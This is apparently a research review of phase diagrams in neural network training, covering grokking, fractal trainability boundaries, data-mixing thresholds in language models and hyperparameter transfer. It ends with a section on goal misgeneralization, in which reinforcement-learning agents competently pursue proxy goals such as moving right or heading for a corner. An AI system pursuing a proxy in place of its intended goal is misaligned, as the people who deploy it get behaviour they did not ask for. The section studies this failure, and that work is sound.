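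The fifth power does not apply to most of the maps in this report, because the answer to a modular sum is a single symbol. But each answer is still either right or wrong, and a 90% cut-off draws a sharp boundary even where accuracy changes gradually.

But some jumps remain when the score is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports the same tipping point on multiple-choice exams whether the score is accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, or the squared error of the predicted probabilities. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, with 200 seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The two groups remained when the researchers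 replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst symbol in each answer.

The best evidence for modular addition comes from a measure that ignores the answers. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, gave trained transformers held-out sums and recorded how the signals in a late layer varied from sum to sum. They then calculated

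contrast = log(variance in the five strongest directions ÷ variance in all other directions)

The contrast is 0 if the five directions account for half the variance and about 2.2 if they account for 90%. A network that adds by rotation should have a high contrast, because it needs only a few frequencies.

Bi and colleagues used the modulus as the system size. They trained networks from 50 seeds at each of 10 data fractions for 13 prime moduli, then ran a finer sweep near the boundary with moduli up to 397. The contrast rose with the data fraction, more steeply for larger moduli. The boundary stayed near a data fraction of 0.39 in the broad sweep and 0.42 in the finer one. Differences between seeds peaked near the boundary, and the peak kept growing with the modulus instead of leveling off. Physicists expect this continued growth at a true transition but not at a gradual crossover.

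The evidence is good but has limits. Bi and colleagues compared the growth of the peak with only one simple formula for leveling off. They also kept the network's width at 128, so a much larger modulus would eventually test whether the network had enough capacity. They could not tell whether the transition was first-order. One statistic suggested that it was at the largest moduli, but the seeds formed a single cluster, and coexistence should produce two.

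### The choice of held-out examples

Tian and colleagues found that whether a network groks can depend on how mirror-image sums, such as 12 + 30 and 30 + 12, are split between the training and held-out sets. None of the earlier maps include this setting. The two sums have the same answer, so having one in the training set gives a strong hint about the other. When a researcher trains on a random half of all sums, about half of the held-out sums have their mirror image in the training set. Tian and colleagues removed these hints by keeping each pair together, either in training or held out.

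One experiment trained a two-layer transformer without weight decay on addition modulo 97, using 4,705 of the 9,409 sums. The network grokked when the sums were split randomly between training and validation. Another split used the same network, optimizer and amount of data, but kept mirror images (a + b and b + a) in the same set. Validation accuracy then stayed low for all 150,000 steps, in ten repetitions with different seeds and splits.

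They explain the difference by coverage, the share of sums for which the training set contains at least one of the two orders. Coverage is about 75% with a random half and 50% when mirror images stay together. They varied it in two ways:

| What they varied | No complete grokking | Clear grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mirror pairs kept together | 70% (coverage 65%) | 60% (coverage 68%) |
| Size of a random training set | 40% of sums (coverage 64%) | 45% of sums (coverage 69%) |

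(The definition of coverage implies nearly 70% for the 60% case, not 68%.) Both experiments put the threshold at about the same coverage, so the number of different facts in the training set seems to matter more than the number of examples. Liu and colleagues had already accounted for this in their toy network by counting the two orders as one example. The network could still grok, so keeping mirror images together doesn't prevent grokking when coverage is high enough.

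The failed runs also cast doubt on two signs of grokking, because they showed both without generalizing in the time allowed. Their training loss had the sudden spikes, called slingshots, that often accompany grokking, and their weights had a weak version of the periodic pattern that networks use to add by rotation.

Tian and colleagues propose a geometric explanation of grokking. They consider two regions of weight space: the training region, where loss is low on the training examples, and the validation region, where loss is low on the held-out examples. A network groks if it first enters the part of the training region outside the validation region and later drifts into the overlap. If the two regions almost coincide, almost no weights fit the training examples without also fitting the held-out ones, so the network either generalizes at once or fails to train.

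They tested this with maps of learning rate against weight decay. The task was to find the remainder of x^y after division by 1997, with x and y running from 0 up to a limit. As they raised the number of possible values for x and y from 97 to 1997, memorization became rarer and then vanished from the map. Comprehension appeared and spread, and confusion was common when there were more values. None of these maps showed grokking. When they changed the divisor to 997, grokking appeared at intermediate ranges of x and y. In their account, grokking requires enough data to determine the rule, but little enough for the network to memorize.

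### Do data and architecture come first?

Tian and colleagues conclude that architecture and data are the primary causes of grokking, while learning rate, weight decay and starting weights are secondary. Part of this follows from the definitions. If a network cannot fit its training set without also fitting the held-out examples, no learning rate will make it memorize first. The maps are also consistent with the claim, but they have several weaknesses as evidence for it:

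- Each map used one seed and one set of starting weights.
- After two confusion results in a row at one learning rate, the researchers filled in the higher weight decays as confusion without training those networks.
- The paper describes the total number of training steps as rising with the range of x and y. Its formula actually gives 150,000 steps at 97 and 62,000 at 1997, so networks had less time on the larger task.
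- The largest training set has about two million examples, while the network has fewer than a million weights. It may simply have been too small to memorize them.

The last point is compatible with the geometric explanation, but it means the maps aren't separate evidence that the two regions line up. Tian and colleagues also tried to measure the alignment by training networks to do well on one half of the data and badly on the other. This became harder as the range grew, but accuracy on both halves fell almost to zero, and they acknowledge that the networks may just have become harder to train.

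The experiment with mirror images is more convincing, but it used a single learning rate schedule and no weight decay, so it can't show whether those settings matter more than the data. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked on a random 30% of sums modulo 113, a coverage of only 51%, with a weight decay of 1. Their architecture also differed, so weight decay may not be the reason they grokked at such low coverage. Bi and colleagues used the same weight decay and found a boundary close to the 40% to 45% of sums at which Tian and colleagues' networks began to grok, which suggests that weight decay matters less. Repeating the mirror-image experiment at several weight decays would test this with fairly little compute.

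The evidence so far suggests that data and architecture determine which phases are possible, and that learning rate and weight decay help select among them. A phase diagram that varies only learning rate and weight decay is a slice through a larger space, and even the choice of held-out examples can change how it looks.

### Two grammars from the same data

Chance matters most when two solutions fit the training data equally well. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studied this by training transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule). For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the hierarchical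 rule correctly gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule moves "doesn't".

All the training questions fitted both rules, so the only evidence favoring one over the other came from statements that the networks also learned to copy. Statements with a clause between the subject and its verb, like the second unicorn sentence, favor the hierarchical rule, while those with a simpler structure favor the linear one. Qin and colleagues varied the mix of statements and trained 50 networks with different random seeds on each mix. Every network was perfect on new questions of the kind seen in training. On questions where the rules disagree, a network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

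None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when the training data had no statements of the first kind. With mixed data, the outcome depended on the seed. Some runs settled on one of the rules and ended with a score of 100% or 0%. In others, the score kept swinging during training, and many of these ended in between. When the copied statements had fewer than 5 sentence structures, networks memorized the statements. With 5 to 20 structures, many runs were unstable, and with 50 or more, runs reliably settled on a rule.

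This looks somewhat like coexistence at a first-order boundary. Two solutions are possible at the same settings, which one a network learns depends on chance, and the data mix changes the odds. Zhao and colleagues also compared networks of different depths, with 80 seeds each. At three layers, the scores formed one group around 70%. At six layers they split, with most networks at 100% and some at 0%. A physicist would look for clusters that separate as the system grows at a first-order transition, but this comparison covers only two depths.

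The unstable runs fit less well. A small physical system near such a boundary can flip between phases, but it should spend most of its time in one or the other. Many of the unstable networks had intermediate scores, so they were probably applying different rules to different sentences. Zhao and colleagues also found both rules at widely separated data mixes, including one in which all the copied statements favored the hierarchical rule. Coexistence in equilibrium would be confined to a narrow boundary, so a wide band is more like metastability, where a network stays with whichever rule it happened to learn early. Neither study tested this by changing the data mix after a network had settled on a rule.

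Zhao and colleagues also show why one run per setting is misleading. In their addition task, the most common result jumped from failure to success at one network size, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. A researcher with one run at each size could see a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seed.

### Borders that stay rough under magnification

Even with the seed fixed, a boundary can be too irregular for a coarse grid to capture. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained a tiny network at millions of combinations of two learning rates, one for each layer, and recorded whether training converged or diverged. He kept finding finer structure as he magnified the boundary over more than ten orders of magnitude. He found such boundaries in six versions of the experiment, including one with small random batches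 and one with a single training example.

In *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, Torkamandi (2025) found similar borders for a transformer with about 96,000 weights that learned to predict Shakespeare's text character by character. Torkamandi considered Sohl-Dickstein's test of convergence too weak and used a stricter one, so the rough border does not seem to come from one particular cut-off.

The fractal dimension of a border shows how much a finer grid helps. It is 1 for a smooth curve and approaches 2 for a border so tangled that it nearly fills the area around it. The share of grid cells that the border passes through is proportional to

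(cell size)^(2 − dimension)

Making the cells ten times narrower cuts the share of uncertain cells to a tenth if the dimension is 1, but only to about a third if it is 1.55. At 1.98, close to the highest value Torkamandi measured, the share falls by less than 5%. In such a region, two neighboring points that both train successfully are weak evidence that a point between them will too.

Some interpolation is still safe. Torkamandi's map has a large stable region inside the rough border. Sohl-Dickstein notes that some stretches of the border cannot be fractal, such as where the first layer learns so slowly that the problem reduces to linear regression. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) reports that fractal borders appeared in simple test problems only once the loss surface was rough enough to have bumps.

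These experiments also concern the border between training that works and training that fails, whose closest counterpart on the earlier maps is the edge of the confusion phase. Sohl-Dickstein mentions that a fractal border could in principle separate runs that converge to different solutions, but he did not observe one. The border between memorization and generalization may well be smoother, especially where it depends on a time limit. Until someone maps that border at finer resolution, a researcher would do better to interpolate the share of seeds that generalize than the label of a single run, because averaging over seeds should blur much of any fine structure.

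### What a sound map should report

A sound phase diagram should give the probability of each outcome, with an estimate of its uncertainty. Five seeds per point are too few near a boundary. If 80% of runs generalize at some setting, all five will do so about a third of the time, and the setting will appear to generalize every time. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* sets a better example. It estimates the boundary in weight decay from 210 runs and gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.011 to 0.020. The split between training and held-out examples should also vary with the seed. Bi and colleagues kept the split fixed for all 50 seeds at each point, so their error estimates leave out the effect that Tian and colleagues discovered.

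Researchers should publish the accuracy curves, or at least redraw the map with several cut-offs and a longer time limit. A measure without a cut-off, such as the loss or the contrast that Bi and colleagues used, also helps. To support the claim that a boundary is a phase transition, they should map several system sizes and show that the boundary gets sharper and its position settles as the system grows. The system can grow through a larger modulus, a deeper network or a larger training set, and each tests something different.

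Testing whether the solution depends on training history requires two sweeps. The researcher trains a network at one end of an axis, changes the setting in small steps while continuing to train the same network, and then reverses the steps. If the solution changes at different points on the way out and back, and longer training at each step doesn't close the gap, both solutions can persist between those points. *Phase Transitions between Accuracy Regimes in L2 regularized Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which networks trained from scratch at each penalty strength lost accuracy at a weaker penalty than a network whose penalty rose gradually. *Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (2026) derives this kind of history dependence for deep linear networks. For the grammar experiment, the researcher would start with a network that had learned the hierarchical rule and slowly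 add statements that favor the linear rule.

All this takes a lot of computing. Tian and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per cell on one graphics processor, or 2.1 days for a full map of 121 cells. At that rate, 20 seeds per cell would take six weeks. It takes less computing to scan the whole map with a few seeds, then do most of the runs where those seeds disagree or where neighboring cells have different labels.

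## Do these maps hold for ordinary vision and language models?

These maps partly hold for ordinary vision and language models. Researchers have found phase-like regions in image classifiers and in language models with billions of weights, but the labels for these regions usually describe how well training went, how closely two networks agree, or whether a model has stored a set of facts. For networks trained on modular addition, by contrast, a label can identify the method the network uses.

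### Load and temperature in image classifiers

Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, trained thousands of networks, mostly versions of ResNet18, a standard image classifier. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The main map plots width against batch size. Batch size sets the "temperature", and smaller batches are hotter. Width sets the "load", which is the amount and quality of the data relative to the size of the network, so a narrow network has a high load. Each point on the map is an average of five runs.

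Nobody can write down the correct algorithm for recognizing a frog, so Yang and colleagues could not label networks by method. They used the training loss and three other measurements:

- Sharpness is how steeply the loss rises around the final weights.
- Mode connectivity shows whether a path of good weights joins two separately trained networks.
- Similarity compares the outputs of two such networks on the same inputs, which here were blends of training images.

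To measure connectivity, the researchers train a curve through weight space that joins the two networks and keeps the loss as low as possible. They then calculate

connectivity = average training error of the two networks − training error at the point on the curve that differs most from that average

Suppose both networks misclassify 1% of the training images and the worst point on the curve between them misclassifies 21%. The connectivity is −20, and a barrier separates the networks. If both misclassify 40% and a point between them misclassifies only 10%, the connectivity is +30, which means training failed to find better weights that existed. A value near zero means the error rate along the whole curve is about the same as at its ends.

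| Phase | Training loss | Sharpness | Connectivity | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | High | Negative | Not used |
| II | High | High | Positive | Not used |
| III | Low | Low | Negative | Not used |
| IV-A | Low | Low | Near zero | Lower |
| IV-B | Low | Low | Near zero | Higher |

Noisy training leads to phases I and II, and less noisy training leads to III and IV. Widening the network moves it from I to II or from III to IV. Test accuracy was highest in phase IV-B. Sharpness alone could not have predicted test accuracy, because networks in III and IV-A were almost equally flat but those in III did worse on new images. Yang and colleagues call the gradual change from IV-A to IV-B a crossover.

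Phase III looks a little like memorization, since both combine a low training loss with worse results on new inputs. But a classifier in phase III is only less accurate than one in phase IV, while a network that has memorized modular sums has learned nothing useful about sums outside its training set. When Yang and colleagues gave 10% of the images random labels, a band of poor test accuracy appeared along the boundary where the training loss drops. Some narrow networks then did best on new images at temperatures too high for them to fit the training set. This result came from runs with a constant learning rate.

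The phases also appeared with other image datasets and architectures, but six-layer transformers translating German into English had negative connectivity at every width tested, up to 512. More training data made connectivity worse while improving test accuracy, so a good value of one measurement doesn't guarantee a good network.

All these measurements use only training data, so they can be made when no test set exists. However, similarity shows that networks agree but not what they agree on. It would be high if every network recognized cows by the grass behind them. It can also be high when networks have learned different rules, as it would be for the networks in Qin and colleagues' grammar experiment if the inputs were ordinary questions.

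### The same phases in other architectures

In *A Model Zoo on Phase Transitions in Neural Networks*, Schürholt, Meynent and colleagues (2025) tested how widely the scheme applies. They trained about 2,500 networks with 11,000 to 900 million weights, including ResNets, image transformers, 264 versions of the language model GPT-2, and networks that solve a physics equation. They used three random seeds for most combinations of load and temperature.

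They found all the phases in every group, although the layout depended on the architecture and task. Transformers had a sharp transition at high temperature and low load that ResNets and the physics networks lacked. The most accurate physics networks were also in sharp regions of the loss, the opposite of the pattern in image classifiers. The connectivity measurements for GPT-2 were noisy because the researchers had to use the loss instead of the error rate.

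ResNets from phase IV usually adapted better to a related set of images than ResNets from other phases, but the best region of the map shifted when the new images were less closely related. A map of pretraining (the first, general round of training) is therefore only a rough guide to results after fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower task.

The phases are already named inconsistently. Yang and colleagues use IV-B for the networks with high similarity and the best accuracy. Schürholt and colleagues define IV-B as overfitted, with low similarity, but then describe it in their results as the phase with the best accuracy. Comparing the two maps therefore requires checking the measurements rather than relying on the names.

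Schürholt and colleagues suggest that their GPT-2 map should apply to much larger models if the amount of data grows in proportion. They base this on scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and amount of data, but they did not train larger models to check. Scaling laws predict loss, so they would not show whether two models with the same loss had learned the same thing.

### Using the map to prune a network

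Pruning removes many of a trained network's weights so that it needs fewer resources to run, and is usually followed by some retraining. The standard advice is to train the full network to completion first. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *A Three-regime Model of Network Pruning* that this is good advice only for light pruning.

They trained image classifiers for 10 to 160 epochs, pruned them to between 5% and 80% of their weights, and retrained the remaining weights. The load axis was the share of weights kept, and the temperature axis was the length of the first round of training, with shorter training counted as hotter. For each pruned network, they retrained two copies with different random batches and checked the straight line between them for a barrier.

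After 160 epochs of initial training, there was a clear barrier when they kept 5%, 7% or 10% of the weights, and stopping the initial training earlier reduced the final error. When they kept 14%, 20% or 40%, there was no clear barrier and stopping earlier did not help. The results were similar when they changed the batch size instead of the training length, and when they tested other architectures and a translation task.

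This is a practical use of a phase diagram. Once researchers know the map's general shape, they can tell from one measurement on one pruned network which way to change a setting, without filling in the grid. The method works because they can measure a barrier directly and the goal is simply a lower test error.

### Grokking outside arithmetic

Long delays between fitting and generalizing are hard to find in ordinary image training. To produce one with handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues had to shrink the training set and enlarge the starting weights. They also replaced the usual classification loss with squared error. The delay grew rapidly as they reduced the training set further.

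The two main changes probably play different roles. Tian and colleagues argue that the small training set lets the network fit the training images without fitting the held-out ones, while the enlarged weights affect the path training takes. They conclude that grokking is a warning sign that the network has too little data for its size, and that with enough data every setting would be either trainable or untrainable.

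If so, much of the diagram from modular arithmetic would disappear when training data is plentiful. The maps of image classifiers support this only in part. Phases I and II resemble failed training, but phases III and IV both fit the training images and still differ in accuracy. CIFAR-10 may be too small to remove such differences.

Work on language has produced similar results. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made small language models grok by changing the weight decay and the scale of the starting weights. The models generalized only above a critical amount of data, and this amount grew with model size. The transition was smoother on language than on modular arithmetic.

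Ordinary pretraining raises another difficulty, because a model sees most of its text only once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) studied this case in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* and report that loss on some groups of training text settled before performance on related tests began to improve, with the timing differing between groups. These are stages in the training of one model, so they don't show how the outcome would change with learning rate or weight decay.

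### When a language model ignores rare facts

The clearest boundary in language-model training concerns the mix of data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people into educational web text. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, in varied wording. The order parameter was the share of these facts that a model could complete exactly.

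One axis was the size of the model, and the other was the biographies' share of the training text. Gu and colleagues trained most models on 32 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 320,000 biographies, a model with 70 million weights recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up 25% of the text or less. Its recall rose steadily as their share increased above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, a model with 410 million weights went from almost no recall at a 30% share to 80% recall at a 40% share. Increasing the model's size at a fixed share had a similar effect. A boundary in the data mix also appeared in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights.

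This boundary passes two of the tests from the previous section. First, it isn't just a result of too little training. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model 16 times as long, for a total of about 3,000 exposures to each biography, and it still recalled almost nothing. Second, the transition also appears in the loss, so it was not created by all-or-nothing scoring.

Gu and colleagues explain the boundary by treating the model as a container with limited room. An ideal model would use each unit of its capacity where it lowers the total loss most. Suppose one more unit lowers the loss on biographies by 10 or the loss on web text by 2, in made-up units. The benefit to the total loss depends on the share of each kind of text:

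| Biographies' share | Benefit of learning biographies | Benefit of learning web text | Better use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 10 = 1.0 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | Web text |
| 20% | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 | Biographies |

The two uses are equally good at a share of 1/6, or about 17%. A larger model has already learned the most useful patterns in the web text, so another unit might lower the web loss by only 1. The threshold then falls to 1/11, or about 9%. The biographies all appear equally often, so they all become worth learning at the same point.

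To turn this into a prediction, Gu and colleagues assume that the loss on web text falls as a power of the model's capacity M, with exponent α. The benefit of one more unit is then proportional to M^(−α−1). Setting the two benefits equal gives, for small shares,

threshold share ∝ 1 ÷ (p × M^(α+1))

where p is how often each fact appears within the biographies. They measured α as about 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283 for model size. A separate experiment, in which some biographies were much more common than others, gave 1.152. Using the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. The predicted exponent gives about 19 times.

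Gu and colleagues also tested existing language models, including the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families, on questions about real people and things. Nobody outside the developers could count how often each fact appeared in the training data, so the team used Wikipedia page views as a substitute. The minimum popularity at which a model reliably recalled a fact generally fell with model size, roughly as a power law.

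The theory suggests that removing data can help. A model with 410 million weights learned almost none of 1.28 million biographies, even when they made up 30% of the text. When Gu and colleagues kept a random half of the biographies, so that the model saw each one more often, it recalled 37% of the facts. Keeping 56% raised recall to 40%, but keeping 62.5% dropped it to almost zero.

The theory doesn't require a discontinuity. Just above the threshold, an ideal model would store a few facts, then more as its capacity or the share increased, until it had stored them all. This steep ramp looks like a jump when the facts take up little of the model's capacity or when the grid is coarse. The theory also doesn't describe two lasting outcomes at the same settings, so the results are not evidence of a first-order transition.

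The boundary also separates learning something from not learning it. Gu and colleagues found a similar threshold when models learned to calculate the slope of a line, but they did not test whether models on opposite sides of it used different methods. Facts in real text also vary in frequency and difficulty. Each may have its own threshold, so overall performance could improve smoothly.

Even so, this result is a problem for anyone who wants to apply maps of small models to large ones. A small model can show no benefit from data that a larger model would learn well. If only a few training examples show which of two rules is correct, a small model might fail to learn from them while a larger one succeeds.

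### Phases of hidden states

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "phase" in yet another sense. The axes of its diagram are internal properties of the model rather than training settings.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Every layer of the model moves the points. For one document at one layer, Song and colleagues calculate two quantities:

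- Document distinguishability is the squared distance between the center of the document's points and the center of other documents' points, divided by a measure of the spread within the document.
- Document dimension is the effective number of directions in which the document's points vary. If they vary equally in 100 directions and not at all in the others, it is 100.

A document traces a path on the diagram as it passes from layer to layer. Song and colleagues compared eight trained models with 156 untrained runs, in which random numbers replaced the weights inside the layers. With small random weights, most paths drifted toward a region where a document's tokens become nearly indistinguishable, and with large ones, most drifted toward a region where documents are hard to tell apart. The paths of all eight trained models entered a small central region and stayed there, with distinguishability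 near 1 and dimension near 117.

Song and colleagues also followed the model Pythia-1.4B through training. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states in the central region rose from near zero to a large majority. They interpret this as a phase transition with training time as the control parameter, but in the terms used here it is a change of stage.

This diagram could help someone check whether a model has begun to train properly, but it is less informative about which solution the model has learned. Song and colleagues drew the boundary between phases using the trained and untrained models themselves, so the trained models would be expected to fall on the right side. It is more interesting that the trained models are so close together, despite coming from four institutions with different data and training methods. But this closeness also limits the diagram, because models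 that differ in many ways occupy almost the same place. Song and colleagues did not test whether models with different goals or reasoning methods would separate.

The scale of the starting weights is the only setting in the study that resembles a hyperparameter, and it varies only among the untrained networks. Mapping training settings to these internal phases would require many training runs with different settings.

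### What a full map would cost

Testing 20 learning rates and 20 weight decays, with 5 seeds for each combination, takes 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 runs. The table gives the estimated time on a single graphics processor. The first row uses the 25 minutes per run that Tian and colleagues needed. The other rows assume about six operations per weight per token and a processor that carries out 400 trillion operations per second.

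| Network | One run | 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer on modular arithmetic | 25 minutes | 35 days |
| Language model with 410 million weights, 32 billion tokens | 2.3 days | 12.5 years |
| Language model with 7 billion weights, 140 billion tokens | 170 days | 930 years |

A thousand processors would shorten the last figure to about 11 months. The total computation would still be 2,000 times that of training one model, and the largest current models are far bigger. Measuring the trained models adds more computation. Schürholt and colleagues used 16 H100 processors for 30 days to train their collection, then another 14 days to measure sharpness, connectivity and similarity.

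A third axis with 20 values would raise the number of runs to 40,000. Schürholt and colleagues hope to avoid this by combining many settings into load and temperature. This works when the settings have the same effect, but they often don't. Yang and colleagues treat a higher learning rate and stronger weight decay as two ways to raise the temperature. In Liu and colleagues' toy network, the two had different effects, which a single temperature axis would hide.

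Single-pass training removes the order parameter behind the original four phases. When a model sees each text only once, its loss on the next batch is a loss on unseen text. Training and validation accuracy are nearly the same, so the gap between them cannot reveal memorization. Researchers have to add repeated data, such as the biographies in Gu and colleagues' experiments, or find another way to test what the model has stored.

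The remaining obstacle is that nobody has a list of the algorithms a model might use to write an essay or decide whether to follow an instruction. For modular addition and in-context learning, researchers could compare networks with a short list of known algorithms. A researcher can still design inputs on which two suspected rules disagree, but this doesn't test for rules that nobody has thought of.

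### Can small models stand in for large ones?

Hyperparameter transfer is the best reason to think that a full map of large models is unnecessary. Developers already tune some settings on small models and use them on large ones. Copying them unchanged fails because the best learning rate usually changes with width. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues (2022) solved much of this problem in *Tensor Programs V* with a set of scaling rules called the maximal update parametrization.

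Adam, the usual training algorithm for transformers, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step. If the changes to a unit's n incoming weights all push in the same direction, the unit's total input shifts by about n × learning rate. Doubling the width doubles this shift, so a step that was safe in a narrow network can be too large in a wide one. To keep the shift constant, the learning rate for hidden layers must be proportional to 1/n. A rate of 0.01 at a width of 256 becomes 0.0025 at a width of 1,024. Similar rules set the scale of the starting weights and the output layer.

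With these rules, the best base learning rate stays nearly the same as the network gets wider. *Tensor Programs V* describes a search on a model with 40 million weights for settings that were then used to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The large model did better than the published version of the same size, and the search used only 7% as much compute as training it once. A grid of runs that would take too much compute on the large model can therefore be done on the small one.

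Theory also gives a reason to expect some of the solution to carry over from small networks to large ones. Luo and colleagues showed that how starting weights scale with width determines whether a very wide network is lazy or learns new features. The maximal update rules keep feature learning active at every width, so widening a network that learns features does not make it lazy. Since laziness affects whether a network groks, this should remove one cause of disagreement between small and large maps.

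*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) found that wide networks of different sizes had nearly identical loss curves early in training and agreed on individual test examples. On a simple image task, the agreement lasted throughout training. On harder tasks, including language modeling, differences grew as training continued.

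But we would also expect two networks to agree on ordinary test examples if they had learned different rules with equal scores, and these experiments did not use inputs designed to separate such rules. The transfer method also has a gap that matters here, because most grokking maps have weight decay as an axis. *Tensor Programs V* lists weight decay and dropout among the settings that should not be expected to transfer, since the right amount depends on both the model and the data.

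Some boundaries should move with model size under any scaling rules. In the theory of Gu and colleagues, the threshold comes from the limited capacity of an ideal learner, so changing the learning rate cannot keep it in place. Extra width also moved a boundary in the Markov chain experiments of Park, Lubana and colleagues. Repeating those experiments under the maximal update rules could show how much of the shift comes from capacity and how much from a change in training speed.

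Even a boundary that moves with model size can be predictable, as Gu and colleagues' threshold was because it followed a power law across several sizes. Researchers could try the same approach with competing solutions, for example by training networks of four or five widths on the grammar task with the maximal update rules and recording the share of seeds that learn each rule at every data mix. If the boundary stayed in place or moved along a smooth curve, they could use a map of small networks to infer something about larger ones. If it moved erratically, matching loss curves would be poor evidence that networks of different widths had learned the same solution.

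## Has anyone mapped where agents learn the wrong goal?

Researchers have made partial maps for agents in small mazes. The main axis is the share of training situations in which a proxy goal conflicts with the intended one. When these conflicts are rare enough, ordinary training produces agents that competently pursue the proxy. The threshold depends on the training method, the length of training and how the maze is presented to the network.

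These agents learn by reinforcement learning. The network acts and receives a reward for some outcomes, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The network gets no correct answers to copy. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the total reward from one attempt at a level, with later rewards usually counting for less.

### A coin that is always on the right

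*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents learning the wrong goal. One demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end. The agent had kept its skill at avoiding obstacles but had not learned the intended goal.

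The coin had always been next to a wall, so the proxy could have been "move right" or "go to the wall". Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the end wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so two parts of the same agent had learned different proxies.

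Langosco and colleagues suggest two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough for the agent to acquire real skill, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not afterward. Almost any complex task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mostly on which goal the network learns more easily. They expect a proxy to have an advantage when it relies on simpler features or gives more frequent feedback.

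The researchers also trained a series of agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Randomizing it in 2% of levels was enough to greatly reduce misgeneralization, and larger shares helped more. This gives a phase diagram with one axis, but it doesn't locate the boundary, because they tested no shares between 0 and 2%.

How much the training levels vary also matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then found coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze where the reward was cheese placed at random near the top-right corner. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region that could hold the cheese was quite large. Even a 2 × 2 region would put the cheese outside the exact corner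 about three times out of four, so frequent small gaps between the corner and the cheese may not be enough to teach the agent to seek the cheese.

If training includes no conflicts, the outcome can depend on chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 maze agents and tested whether they recognized their target by its color or its shape. Retraining an agent with only a different random seed could change its preference. A map with one agent per point would therefore be unreliable in such a region.

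### Cheese in the corner

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked at much smaller shares. In their main example, a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 grid with random walls and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal. In a share α of the training levels, the cheese is in a random place. Most of these are distinguishing levels, meaning that pursuing the proxy earns less than pursuing the intended goal. (A few are not, for example because walls cut off the cheese.)

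A mouse that always goes to the corner loses nothing on the ordinary levels, so its average loss is

loss from pursuing the proxy = α × average loss on a distinguishing level

If returns run from 0 to 1, the loss on any level is at most 1, so when α is 1% the average loss is at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best possible return therefore cannot rule out an agent that pursues only the proxy. The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues extends this to any α no larger than the tolerance, which is 0.02 here. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, and the same agent loses 0.5 on each level by going there, its average loss rises to 0.5.

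The theorem concerns what training can produce. An agent that goes to the cheese is also within 0.02 of the best return, and the theorem doesn't establish which of the two a network is more likely to learn. It also doesn't guarantee safety when α is above the tolerance. If the proxy loses only 0.1 of return on an average distinguishing level, the overall loss stays within 0.02 until α passes 20%.

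### Thresholds in three tasks

To measure where agents switch, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained them on three tasks, using mixes with 0%, between 0.001% and 10%, or 100% distinguishing levels. Ordinary training here means drawing each level at random from a fixed mix.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
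| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |

In Keys and Chests, the agent needs a key for each chest. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so it makes sense to pick up every key. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

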